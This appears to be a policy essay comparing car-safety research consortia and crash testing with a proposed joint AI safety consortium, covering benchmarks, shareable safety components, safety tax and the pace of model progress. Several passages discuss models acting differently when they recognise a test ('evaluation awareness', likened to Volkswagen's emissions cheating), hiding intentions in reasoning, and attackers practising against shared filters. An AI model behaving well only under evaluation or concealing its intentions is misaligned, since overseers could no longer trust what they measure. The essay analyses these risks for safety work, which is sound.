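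Crash theory had not prevented the deaths, but once investigators had seen them, it made the problem easy to diagnose and fairly safe to fix. They could establish that the victims had been too close to the airbag and that a less forceful one would spare many of them. NHTSA predicted from tests with dummies that reducing the force would cut the deaths of children from airbags by 44 percent. In March 1997, at the carmakers' suggestion, it began to allow a gentler alternative to the unbelted barrier test, and almost every new model was using it by the 1999 model year. Over the same calendar years, the rate of such deaths among children was 83 percent lower in those cars than in cars with the original airbags, with no significant increase in risk for adults. When an AI company finds a bad behavior, it can retrain the model and test again, but it has much less basis for predicting how the change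 will affect the model's other behavior. That seems a better contrast between cars and AI than the one about speed.

Crash testers have also had to keep adding tests. The government's original program covered only frontal impacts. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, rates cars on an offset test, in which only part of the car's front takes the impact, and later added a small-overlap test that uses a still narrower part. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found a clear tendency for drivers to die less often in cars with better offset ratings, but the relationship varied across types of vehicle and was not statistically significant in every case.

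A test can also stop being useful because products improve. In Kahane's 1994 study, 49 percent of cars from model years 1979 to 1982 had a poor combined score, but only 9 percent of those from 1987 to 1991 did. He found no significant difference in deaths between cars with exceptional scores and cars with average ones. By then the test could still identify a bad car, but it could not rank the good ones. Similarly, an AI benchmark that every model passes no longer distinguishes between them. Unlike a crash barrier, a benchmark can also have errors in its answer key. This matters a great deal near the top of the scale, where a model marked wrong on the last few questions may have answered them correctly. AI developers also reach the top of a scale much sooner than carmakers did.

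### When the product recognizes the test

The most relevant episode in the history of car testing is Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. In 2006, its engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market and found that they could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides with a car that enough people would buy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they wrote software that detected an official emissions test. Regulators ran the test on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a stationary car turns its wheels, and the car followed a published sequence of speeds. When the software detected the sequence, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. In 2014 the engineers improved the detection by having the software check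 the angle of the steering wheel, presumably because a car on rollers does not need to be steered.

Volkswagen and its sister brands sold about 590,000 cars with software that cheated on emissions tests in the United States over eight model years. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of several cars in ordinary driving and found far more nitrogen oxides than in the laboratory. Company employees misled regulators for another 18 months before the truth came out. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would screen for such software from then on, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies. A physical test with a well-understood measurement gave false results for years because the cars contained a computer and their makers had a reason to cheat.

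An AI model may come to behave differently in tests even if nobody planned it. Researchers call a model's ability to tell an evaluation from ordinary use "evaluation awareness." Test questions can be easy to spot because the situation is suspiciously tidy, a dangerous request comes without any earlier context, or the wording matches a benchmark in the model's training data. Training could encourage the model to use these signs, because developers correct the bad behavior they catch, and they catch much of it in tests. The model could therefore end up behaving well mainly in situations that resemble tests.

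Volkswagen's engineers wrote its test-cheating software as a separate function and a manager authorized it, so somebody at the company always knew about it. Prosecutors could trace it to particular people, and they indicted six of them. If an AI model behaved differently during tests, that tendency would be spread through billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program, and the company that trained the model might be as mistaken about it as everyone else. Partners in a consortium could then share their results honestly and all be wrong about the model.

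Measuring emissions on the road can expose a fraud like Volkswagen's, because ordinary driving constantly produces the same nitrogen oxides that are measured in the laboratory. This remedy is also harder to apply to AI. For common faults, evaluators can examine what models do in real use, and Stanovsky and colleagues recommend something similar when they call for audits of actual outputs in high-risk applications. But evaluators cannot responsibly wait for a terrorist to ask for help with a weapon to see what the model does. For the worst dangers they have to stage the situation, and a capable model may detect that it is staged.

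CAMP faced a similar problem with human drivers. A driver who expects the car ahead to brake reacts sooner than one who doesn't, so the researchers invented the missing indicator light. They could properly surprise each driver only once, whereas AI evaluators can restart the same model with no memory of the previous test and run it thousands of times. But CAMP's researchers could use ordinary experience to judge whether a driver was really distracted, and AI evaluators have little basis for judging whether a model has mistaken the staged situation for a real one.

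Publishing tests would also cause more problems for an AI consortium than it did for CAMP. CAMP could publish its 26 procedures because a radar still has to detect the motorcycle, even if its designers know the test in advance. The questions and answers in a published AI benchmark can end up in the training data of the next generation of models, much as publishing the emissions cycle gave Volkswagen's engineers a pattern to detect. An AI consortium would probably have to keep some of its questions secret and replace them often, which would make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

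### CAMP also began without agreed tests

Supporters of a CAMP for AI can fairly reply that the poor state of AI testing is a reason to set up a consortium, if its purpose is to create tests. CAMP also started without agreed tests for collision warnings. Its report described a "complete absence of data" on how drivers brake for a realistic crash threat while a warning sounds. Three years later, CAMP had a target to drive at, a formula for the timing of warnings and a set of procedures.

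A group of companies could agree to fix several faults in the experiment by Stanovsky and colleagues. They could settle how many wordings to try, check the automated judge against human judges, and run each prompt repeatedly to measure chance variation. CAMP's example suggests how far such an agreement should extend. Its members jointly specified what the complete device should do in a car, but not the sensors, which they regarded as a matter for competition. They left to others the question of how drivers would cope with it in traffic. AI companies could likewise agree on how to measure a behavior while each kept its own way of producing it.

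A benchmark agreed in this way would still not establish that a product is safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* treats benchmark scores as necessary for responsible design but limited to a component, leaving out the people and organizations around it. CAMP's procedures had a similar limitation, which CAMP acknowledged by calling for extensive road trials before anyone relied on the procedures.

The way CAMP arrived at its formula also supports the reply, because it indicates that a test can be trustworthy even when it includes something nobody understands from the inside. Mechanics determines the distance a car travels while braking, but not how hard a frightened driver chooses to brake. Without a theory of the driver's brain, CAMP sampled the behavior of 108 people and fitted an equation to it, which is roughly what an evaluator does with an AI model.

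This was acceptable because drivers are much alike and change slowly. Age and sex made little difference to how people braked in the trials, and there was no reason to expect the drivers of 2005 to brake differently from those of 1997. One careful study could therefore serve every carmaker for years. But a new AI model may respond to the same prompts differently from the previous one, and a rival's model may differ from both, so the partners would have to repeat the sampling for each model.

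CAMP could also use police records to identify the crashes it wanted to prevent. It could design its tests around six kinds of rear-end crash, which together made up 19.5 percent of all crashes in the United States. Evaluators who worry about an AI-assisted biological attack have no such records, and Kahane's method would require several hundred attacks before anyone could say whether the evaluations had predicted them. For frequent harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, a check like his is possible in principle. The companies would have to collect reports of harm in a common form, link each one to a particular version of a model, and adjust for some models attracting riskier users, as the Corvette attracts riskier drivers.

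## Can AI companies share safety work without sharing what makes their models better?

Common tests would help AI companies trust one another's results, but a research consortium also has to work on the models it tests, which can expose information a company wants to keep secret. Carmakers mostly avoided this problem by studying separable components. A company could discuss its airbags or warning radar with a rival without revealing anything about its next engine. AI companies can do the same only where the work that makes a model safer is separate from the work that makes it more useful.

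### Separable components in cars

Carmakers generally buy the parts of an airbag system, which are the folded bag, the gas generator and the control unit that triggers it, from specialist suppliers that also sell to their competitors. Stability control comes from suppliers too. It compares the direction the driver is steering with the direction the car is moving, and brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Engineers can measure its effect by repeating the same maneuver on a test track with the system on and off. A warning radar measures the distance and speed of whatever is ahead, so CAMP could write tests for warning devices without asking its members about the rest of the car.

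None of these components is completely separate from the rest of the car. A small, stiff car stops more abruptly in a crash than a large, soft one, so its airbag has to fire sooner. Stability control needs adjusting to each model's weight, tires and suspension. But the carmakers could work together to study how a component works and how to test it, and then tune it for their own models in private.

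Safety work on body structure is harder to share. The metal that absorbs a crash also determines much of the car's weight, cost, interior space and appearance, and nobody can remove it and test it alone. Still, the Detroit companies studied composite materials together in their first joint project.

Radar raises another problem because a component can be easy to separate and still become something rivals want to keep to themselves. CAMP studied radar in the 1990s as a way to warn drivers, but the same measurements let a car keep its distance from the one ahead without the driver's help. Carmakers combined this with cameras and automatic steering in driver-assistance packages that they charge extra for. CAMP's members had already protected themselves by leaving the sensors out of their joint specification.

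### Where safety sits in an AI system

An AI company can try to make its product safer at several points, from choosing the training data to deciding who may use the finished model.

| Where the safety work happens | Can the company remove it? | Can it test it alone? | Can rivals share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Only by training again | No, it has to train models with and without the change | Filtering rules and safety examples, yes; the full data, hardly |
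| Training methods | Not cleanly, because they change the whole model | No | The method, yes; the data that makes it work well, hardly |
| Input and output filters | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some tuning |
| Monitoring | Yes | Partly, on recorded use | The tools, yes; customers' conversations, hardly |
| Access limits | Yes | Partly, by trying to get around them | The methods, yes; joint decisions about customers carry legal risk |

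A filter is the closest thing in AI to an airbag. An input filter checks the user's request before it reaches the main model, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Both can be AI models themselves. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) mentions two models that could serve as filters, Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, which classify whether a text is safe and identify the kind of risk. A company can replace such a filter without retraining the main model, and can test it on a list of dangerous and harmless texts without running the main model.

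Researchers outside Meta already use its safety filter, Llama Guard, on models that Meta did not make. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to judge a model's answers, with the results checked by hand because the filter sometimes flags harmless text. In a product, such a mistake turns away a legitimate customer. Companies that shared a filter would therefore probably want to set their own thresholds, as carmakers tune their own airbags.

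A removable filter also has weaknesses. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter, and an attacker with a copy of a shared filter can practice getting past it in private. Carmakers can share airbag designs without this second risk, because crashes don't adapt to them.

Monitoring means looking for signs of misuse or malfunction while people use the model. One method is anomaly detection, which flags inputs or behavior unlike any the system has encountered before. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) reports that more accurate image-recognition models also tend to detect anomalies better, but that some methods improve detection without much effect on accuracy. Rivals could work on those methods together without helping one another build better models.

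Monitoring is harder to separate from capability when the monitor has to be clever. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 models' scores on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides which were unsafe. Agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, where guessing scores 0.5, and had a rank correlation of 0.71 with scores on a broad test of knowledge. If good monitors have to be capable models, a company that lends its best monitor to a rival is lending a large part of its product.

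Access limits include identity checks, caps on the number of requests, and rules about which customers may use a dangerous ability. They work the same way regardless of a model's internal design, so sharing the methods reveals little about the model. But competitors have a bigger antitrust problem if they decide together whom to serve than if they test a filter together.

Training data is a harder case. A company can remove dangerous material before training, and the rules for doing so may be short. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers wrote a set of trigger phrases and discarded the documents that a language model associated with them. Models trained on the remaining documents produced less harmful text but were slightly worse at predicting language. Companies could easily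 exchange a list of phrases, but to measure its effect, each would have to train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. Discussing the results in detail could reveal what else the data contained.

Experience with other technologies gives reason to doubt that removable parts, such as filters, monitoring and access limits, can provide most of a model's safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense that drew on the development of several technologies and estimated that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions are made early. Companies mostly add removable parts late, after they have built the model.

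### How one training method improves both behavior and usefulness

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a training method that many AI safety researchers have worked on, and it also makes models much easier to sell. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Ouyang and colleagues describe three steps:

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
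2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score.
3. OpenAI adjusted the first model, using another 31,000 prompts, so that its answers got higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model turns people's preferences into numbers. In the standard version, if answer A has the score *r*(A) and answer B has the score *r*(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

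1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point more than another should win about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' rankings as well as possible.

That single score mixes safety and usefulness. A contractor may prefer an answer because it is correct, because it does what the user asked or because it avoids an insult, and the ranking doesn't record which. When the third step raises the score, it trains the model toward all of these at once. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the unintended part of such a gain a "capabilities externality" and expect it because users prefer smarter models. A safety technique like this one, which also makes the model more capable or more saleable, is dual-use.

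OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) credits its InstructGPT models to alignment research, which aims to make models behave as people intend. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model presumably knew less, but it did more of what people wanted. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on one benchmark, and about 25 percent fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on bias. The InstructGPT models were already the default on the service OpenAI sold to developers when it published the announcement.

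OpenAI published InstructGPT's training method in detail, so commercial value doesn't always prevent sharing. But the training prompts came mostly from OpenAI's own customers and were harder for a rival to obtain. Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks. People preferred those models' answers to a baseline model's less than 30 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for InstructGPT against the same baseline. The test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, which favored InstructGPT, but the advantage is realistic because those customers were the ones paying.

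Researchers at Anthropic reached similar conclusions. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already found that modest efforts to make large models helpful, honest and harmless did not reduce their performance. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that the method improved models of 13 and 52 billion parameters on some general tests and made models trained on code better at programming, but smaller models got worse on many tests. It also found tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, although larger reward models handled the two together better.

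Developers have changed the method since these results. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several successors, including direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model from people's preferences without a separate reward model. Companies later began to train "reasoning models," which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The companies rewarded these models when an automatic check found the answer correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025. According to its technical report, a late stage of R1's training aimed to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining the model's reasoning. DeepSeek would find it difficult to explain only the safety part of that stage to a competitor.

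### Measuring how much safety tests track capability

If safety scores rise whenever models become more capable, a company can present a bigger model as a safer one. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated which safety benchmarks make this possible. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most across the models. That combination accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score.

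Ren and colleagues then adjusted the scoring of each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and compared its ranking of the models with their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, they note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5 percent. They treated anything under 40 percent as low.

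| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its refusals | −31.4% |
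| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, and small choices in measurement could decide whether a benchmark did. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, in two ways. Calibration error had the low correlation shown in the table, but the Brier score, another common measure, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term that shrinks when a model is confidently right, so a more accurate model gets a lower, and therefore better, score even if its calibration hasn't improved.

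This suggests that a consortium's project to raise scores on TruthfulQA or MT-Bench could easily become research on making models more capable. A project on resisting jailbreaks seems less likely to expose the companies' secrets, because more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting them.

But the study compared benchmarks across models and did not test any safety technique. Larger models do better on TruthfulQA, yet someone might find a technique that reduces misconceptions without affecting mathematical ability. A technique for resisting jailbreaks could make a model less useful, or require a company to explain how it trains its models. Some of the negative correlations may also reflect which developers had put effort into refusals. The models, which included Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B, are now old.

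Newer work supports the general finding but makes the boundary less clear. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed 48 of them. Benchmarks that all measure bias, for example, should rank models similarly. But Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to others in their own group. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behavior. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

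BBQ, a bias benchmark, shows how this can happen. A typical question says that a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reads carelessly. BBQ's accuracy score was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other measures of bias. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

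They don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several parts that vary independently. Scoring mattered too, since benchmarks judged by an AI model tended to agree with one another whatever they were supposed to measure.

Wang and colleagues found the same sensitivity to scoring in R-Judge. Its official score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, had a correlation of 0.76 with the knowledge test. A program that called every record unsafe would get an official score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. The share of harmless records that a model left alone had a correlation of only 0.16 with the knowledge test. This second correlation was also misleading in a small sample, at 0.85 with nine models and 0.16 with 20.

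Researchers do not even agree on what counts as capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Ren and colleagues had used LMArena ratings as a benchmark of alignment. These votes can reasonably measure either capability or alignment, for the same reason that InstructGPT improved in both at once.

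*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the code and data from *Safetywashing* and found very low correlations among many of the safety benchmarks that don't track capability, although three jailbreak benchmarks were closely correlated. A consortium therefore couldn't use one score to measure the safety work that has no commercial value. It would have to examine each project separately, measuring how a method affects both the safety goal and general ability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend to individual researchers.

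### When safety training lowers performance

Some safety training makes models worse at other things, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. Customers can directly notice a related problem. Desai and colleagues found that the models best at refusing dangerous requests tended to be worst at answering harmless ones that sound dangerous.

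Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the loss in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with one of two sets of suitable responses. One set had short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, and the other had long reasoning written by another model.

| | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
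| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The training that almost eliminated harmful answers also cut accuracy by about half. But it was crude and took ten minutes on eight chips. A frontier AI company would normally mix safety examples with other material and check for such losses. Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that their method lowered scores on reading comprehension and translation, and they recovered much of the loss by also continuing some of the model's original training.

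Alignment also reduces capability more in some models than in others. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applied stronger alignment to two models. The Qwen model rose from 56.4 to 61.1 percent on TruthfulQA but fell from 82.2 to 65.5 percent on school mathematics. The Llama model gained nearly seven points on TruthfulQA and lost only about two in mathematics.

Xie and colleagues suspected that much of the damage came from training a model on another model's writing. They trained a smaller reasoning model on short refusals like those in Huang and colleagues' experiment, and its average accuracy fell from 57.8 to 18.5 percent. They then had the model rewrite the same safety examples in its own words, discarded the failed attempts and trained it on the rest. Accuracy fell only to 48.7 percent, while the share of safe answers on three benchmarks went from 99.5 to 96.3 percent.

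This matters for a consortium because safety examples are among the easiest training materials to share. If Xie and colleagues are right, a company that receives a rival's examples should rewrite them with its own model before using them, just as a carmaker adjusts a supplier's airbag to fit its own body shell. But rewriting helped much less with one of their three sets of examples, raising accuracy by only 3.4 points. Some of the measured losses may also come from the testing. Even before safety training, the model scored 28.7 percent on a broad knowledge test, while an ordinary model of about the same size scored 57.4 percent. Xie and colleagues limited each response to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so some answers may have been cut off or badly formatted.

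Other researchers are trying to prevent safety training from reducing a model's capabilities. *SAVeR²* uses safety rewards that a program can verify and selects training examples of moderate difficulty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed earlier attempts and found that they reduced the loss to a slight one.

A company may refuse to share a safety technique that also improves its model's performance, because sharing it would help rivals compete. If the technique lowers performance, the company loses nothing by sharing it and might be pleased if rivals used it. The difficulty is getting companies to use such a technique in their own products. A company that does so alone makes its model less accurate or more likely to refuse harmless requests, and its customers can move to a rival that hasn't adopted the technique. The research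 can therefore succeed but go unused while every partner waits for another to go first.

The partners could solve this by promising to adopt the technique together, but that would go beyond research. They would be agreeing to make their products measurably worse, which would raise an antitrust problem similar to that of a joint promise to pause development. Carmakers also had reasons not to add costly safety equipment alone. The federal airbag standard removed much of that problem because every company had to meet it.

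### How large the difference from cars is

Much of the difference between AI and cars is one of degree. Car safety also ranges from separate parts that a company can buy to qualities of the whole design. A filter resembles an airbag, while human feedback is closer to body structure, which protects people but also gives them other reasons to buy the car. Forward radar was dual-use too. CAMP could choose projects toward the separable end of this range. AI companies could do the same, but they would leave out more of the important work because so much of a model's behavior comes from training.

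The contrast seems to be more than a matter of degree when a model is retrained. The reasoning model that Huang and colleagues used began as an ordinary chat model, which gave harmful answers to 16.7 percent of their test questions. Other researchers then trained it to reason better. Its average accuracy rose by more than 20 points, but its share of harmful answers rose to 60.4 percent, even though nobody had set out to weaken its refusals.

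A carmaker that fits a more powerful engine may have to adjust the stability control, but it knows which parts to check, and the airbag still works. When an AI company improves its model's reasoning, the new version can stop refusing requests that the earlier one was trained to refuse, and the company may have to repeat the safety training. Jointly developed training techniques and tests would therefore need rechecking with every new model.

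## Can a joint project finish before the technology changes?

If AI companies have to recheck their joint work with every new model, the value of a long project depends on how many models come out while it runs. Carmakers had time for long projects. CAMP's 2001 agreement ran for 42 months, and the devices it studied took decades to go from track testing to nearly every new car.

### From collision warnings to automatic braking

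CAMP started its first project on collision warnings in February 1996, and NHTSA published the results in August 1999. In its report to NHTSA, CAMP did not claim that any available device could meet the new requirements. Ford and General Motors repeated some of the braking trials in Ohio under the 2001 agreement, and Deering reported that the results agreed well with the earlier ones from Michigan.

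Even in the car industry, joint research could start years after the first product. According to AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios* (2022), the first production car with automatic braking was the fourth-generation Honda Inspire, which went on sale in Japan in 2003. Other carmakers soon followed. CAMP's project on automatic braking ran from September 2007 to August 2010.

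*Objective Tests for Automatic Crash Imminent Braking (CIB) Systems* (Carpenter, Feldmann and colleagues, 2011) describes how the team used the three years. The team chose target crashes from accident records, surveyed sensor makers and built prototype cars. It then varied the prototypes' settings to check whether its tests could distinguish better systems from worse ones. During six weeks of driving on public roads, the systems braked unnecessarily when radar reacted to overhead structures and roadside objects, or cameras reacted to shadows. The team validated tests in which the car ahead is stopped, moving slowly or braking. Its pedestrian tests needed more work, which CAMP and NHTSA took up afterwards.

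NHTSA began recommending collision warnings in its consumer ratings with model year 2011. *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP)* (2015) announced that the agency would add automatic braking from model year 2018. One of NHTSA's conditions for recommending a technology is that repeatable tests exist, and CAMP had worked on tests of this kind. But NHTSA did not rely on CAMP alone, since it had also published three reports on its own braking research between 2012 and 2015.

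Carmakers then adopted the devices fairly quickly. The share of vehicles with a collision warning that met NHTSA's criteria rose from about 6 percent in 2011 to 92 percent in 2023, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The equivalent share for automatic braking rose from under 5 percent in 2017 to over 80 percent for model year 2023. Twenty carmakers had promised in 2016 to fit automatic braking to almost all their vehicles by 2022. Each had reached at least 95 percent by the end of 2023, according to a Reuters report published in French by Boursorama as *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Part of the gap between 80 and 95 percent may come from systems that would fail NHTSA's tests, though the two counts also cover slightly different vehicles.

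A legal requirement has taken longer. Congress ordered one in November 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that new cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in the dark. Most carmakers have until September 1, 2029, to comply. The head of the insurers' safety institute told Carrier Management (2024) that the long wait was unnecessary. But the carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025, arguing that the rule was practically impossible to meet with available technology.

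That lawsuit is on hold. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing the deadline from 2029 to September 1, 2031, because the technology had "not progressed as much as expected" and many current systems struggled at high speed and in poor light. The headline of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading, because NHTSA is still asking for comments and the 2029 deadline stands until it adopts the change. A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

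Even if the 2029 date holds, 33 years will have passed since CAMP started work on warnings. Its first warning project and its braking project together took about six of those years. The rest went on product development, gradual adoption and rulemaking, so finishing the research a year sooner would probably not have changed the rule's date much.

### Why carmakers could wait

Carmakers typically sell one generation of a model for about five to seven years, with a smaller update in between. A three-and-a-half-year project can therefore finish within one generation and influence the next. Even a year is short notice for carmakers. When NHTSA planned to add new tests to its ratings for model year 2026, the carmakers' association objected that its members could not redesign their vehicles and book test facilities in time, and NHTSA postponed the change to model year 2027.

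Cars also stay on the road for a long time. Americans have nearly 300 million registered vehicles and buy roughly 16 million new ones a year. If every new vehicle had a new safety feature starting tomorrow, half the vehicles in use would have it in about nine years. By the same rough calculation, a safety finding that arrives a year late misses only about one vehicle in eighteen.

An AI company can move all its customers to a new model within days. If a joint project finishes just after that, its results may describe a model that hardly anyone uses. But the company can deliver a safety fix to all its customers just as quickly, whereas a car sold without automatic braking will probably never have it. Downloaded models are the exception, because the developer cannot make anybody update them.

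Some joint research in the car industry has also failed to lead to the policy it was meant to support. CAMP's members were working on short-range radio between vehicles by the third year of the 2001 program, and NHTSA proposed in early 2017 to require such radios in new cars. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission opened more than half of the reserved radio band to Wi-Fi and similar uses and assigned the rest to a newer, cellular technology. NHTSA withdrew its proposal in 2023. The work had taken so long that a rival technology and competing demand for the airwaves emerged before the rule was adopted.

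### A 42-month project that began with GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If a group of AI companies had begun a joint project that month and given it as much time as CAMP's agreement allowed, it would have ended in September 2026.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into one capability index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The units are arbitrary, but they still allow a comparison between the two halves of the imaginary project. The best score rose 16.5 points in the first 21 months and 24.7 in the next 21, so partners who had planned the second half based on the first would have expected too little progress.

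METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half its attempts. Task length is judged by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at three and a half minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

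METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the tasks involve software, and a model that succeeds half the time still needs supervision. Still, the increase is more than a hundredfold, and no plausible correction would make it small. A consortium could also face METR's problem, since models have outgrown METR's tests even though measuring them is its main work.

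Leading models were also overtaken sooner at the end of this period. GPT-4 had no clear rival for about a year. On September 7, 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first with 53 points in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*). By September 29, the company's page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* listed that newer Anthropic model first with 58 points. A consortium that took a month to agree on which leading models to test could have found its list out of date before testing began.

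### Which questions from 2023 were still worth asking

A group planning safety research in March 2023 could reasonably have chosen to study how to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions. People still needed an answer in 2026, but by then models also acted as agents, and a test of only the model's replies would miss harm done through its actions.

False statements were another likely choice. Ren and colleagues found that, across models, scores on TruthfulQA closely followed general capability. If that also held over time, ordinary progress would have raised the scores without the consortium's help, and the partners would have had trouble showing what their work had added.

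Dangerous independent action by models would have been a better subject for a joint project. Before GPT-4's release, outside testers checked whether it could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reported that it was ineffective at this. A consortium could reasonably have put the subject aside then as remote. By 2026 it was one of the most important, but the partners would have had to replace their test tasks several times to keep them difficult enough.

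The plan would also have had gaps. Reasoning models became products only in late 2024. Researchers could then study whether the steps a model writes out before answering reveal what it is about to do, and whether training might teach it to hide its intentions. Nobody could have planned this work in detail in early 2023. CAMP, by contrast, settled its main projects in its agreement at the start and could mostly keep to them.

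So the partners would have correctly identified many of the dangers but chosen mostly the wrong tests. This matters less if the project can change its tests as it goes, and much more if the partners had agreed in 2023 on a fixed list of deliverables due 42 months later.

### How fast joint AI research could be

One reply is that AI research does not need 42 months. CAMP had to build cars, recruit drivers and wait for the weather. Its distraction project planned to use Ford's driving simulator in poor weather, and test tracks and roads when conditions allowed. CAMP expected its 26 procedures for collision warnings to take two to four weeks for one device, while a model can answer thousands of benchmark questions in hours. OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 evaluation of each other's models took only weeks.

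This is right about running tests on a model but less convincing when the research depends on people. To find out whether a model helps a beginner do dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to recruit beginners and watch them work, which can take months. The partners also need time to interpret a surprising result and decide whether they believe it.

AI may speed up safety research as well. Researchers already use models to write test questions, run experiments and grade answers, and better models should do more of this. But companies use models to develop their next ones too. Safety research will catch up only if AI speeds it up more than it speeds up capability research, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. People also have to check automated graders, which is slow and hard to hand over to another model.

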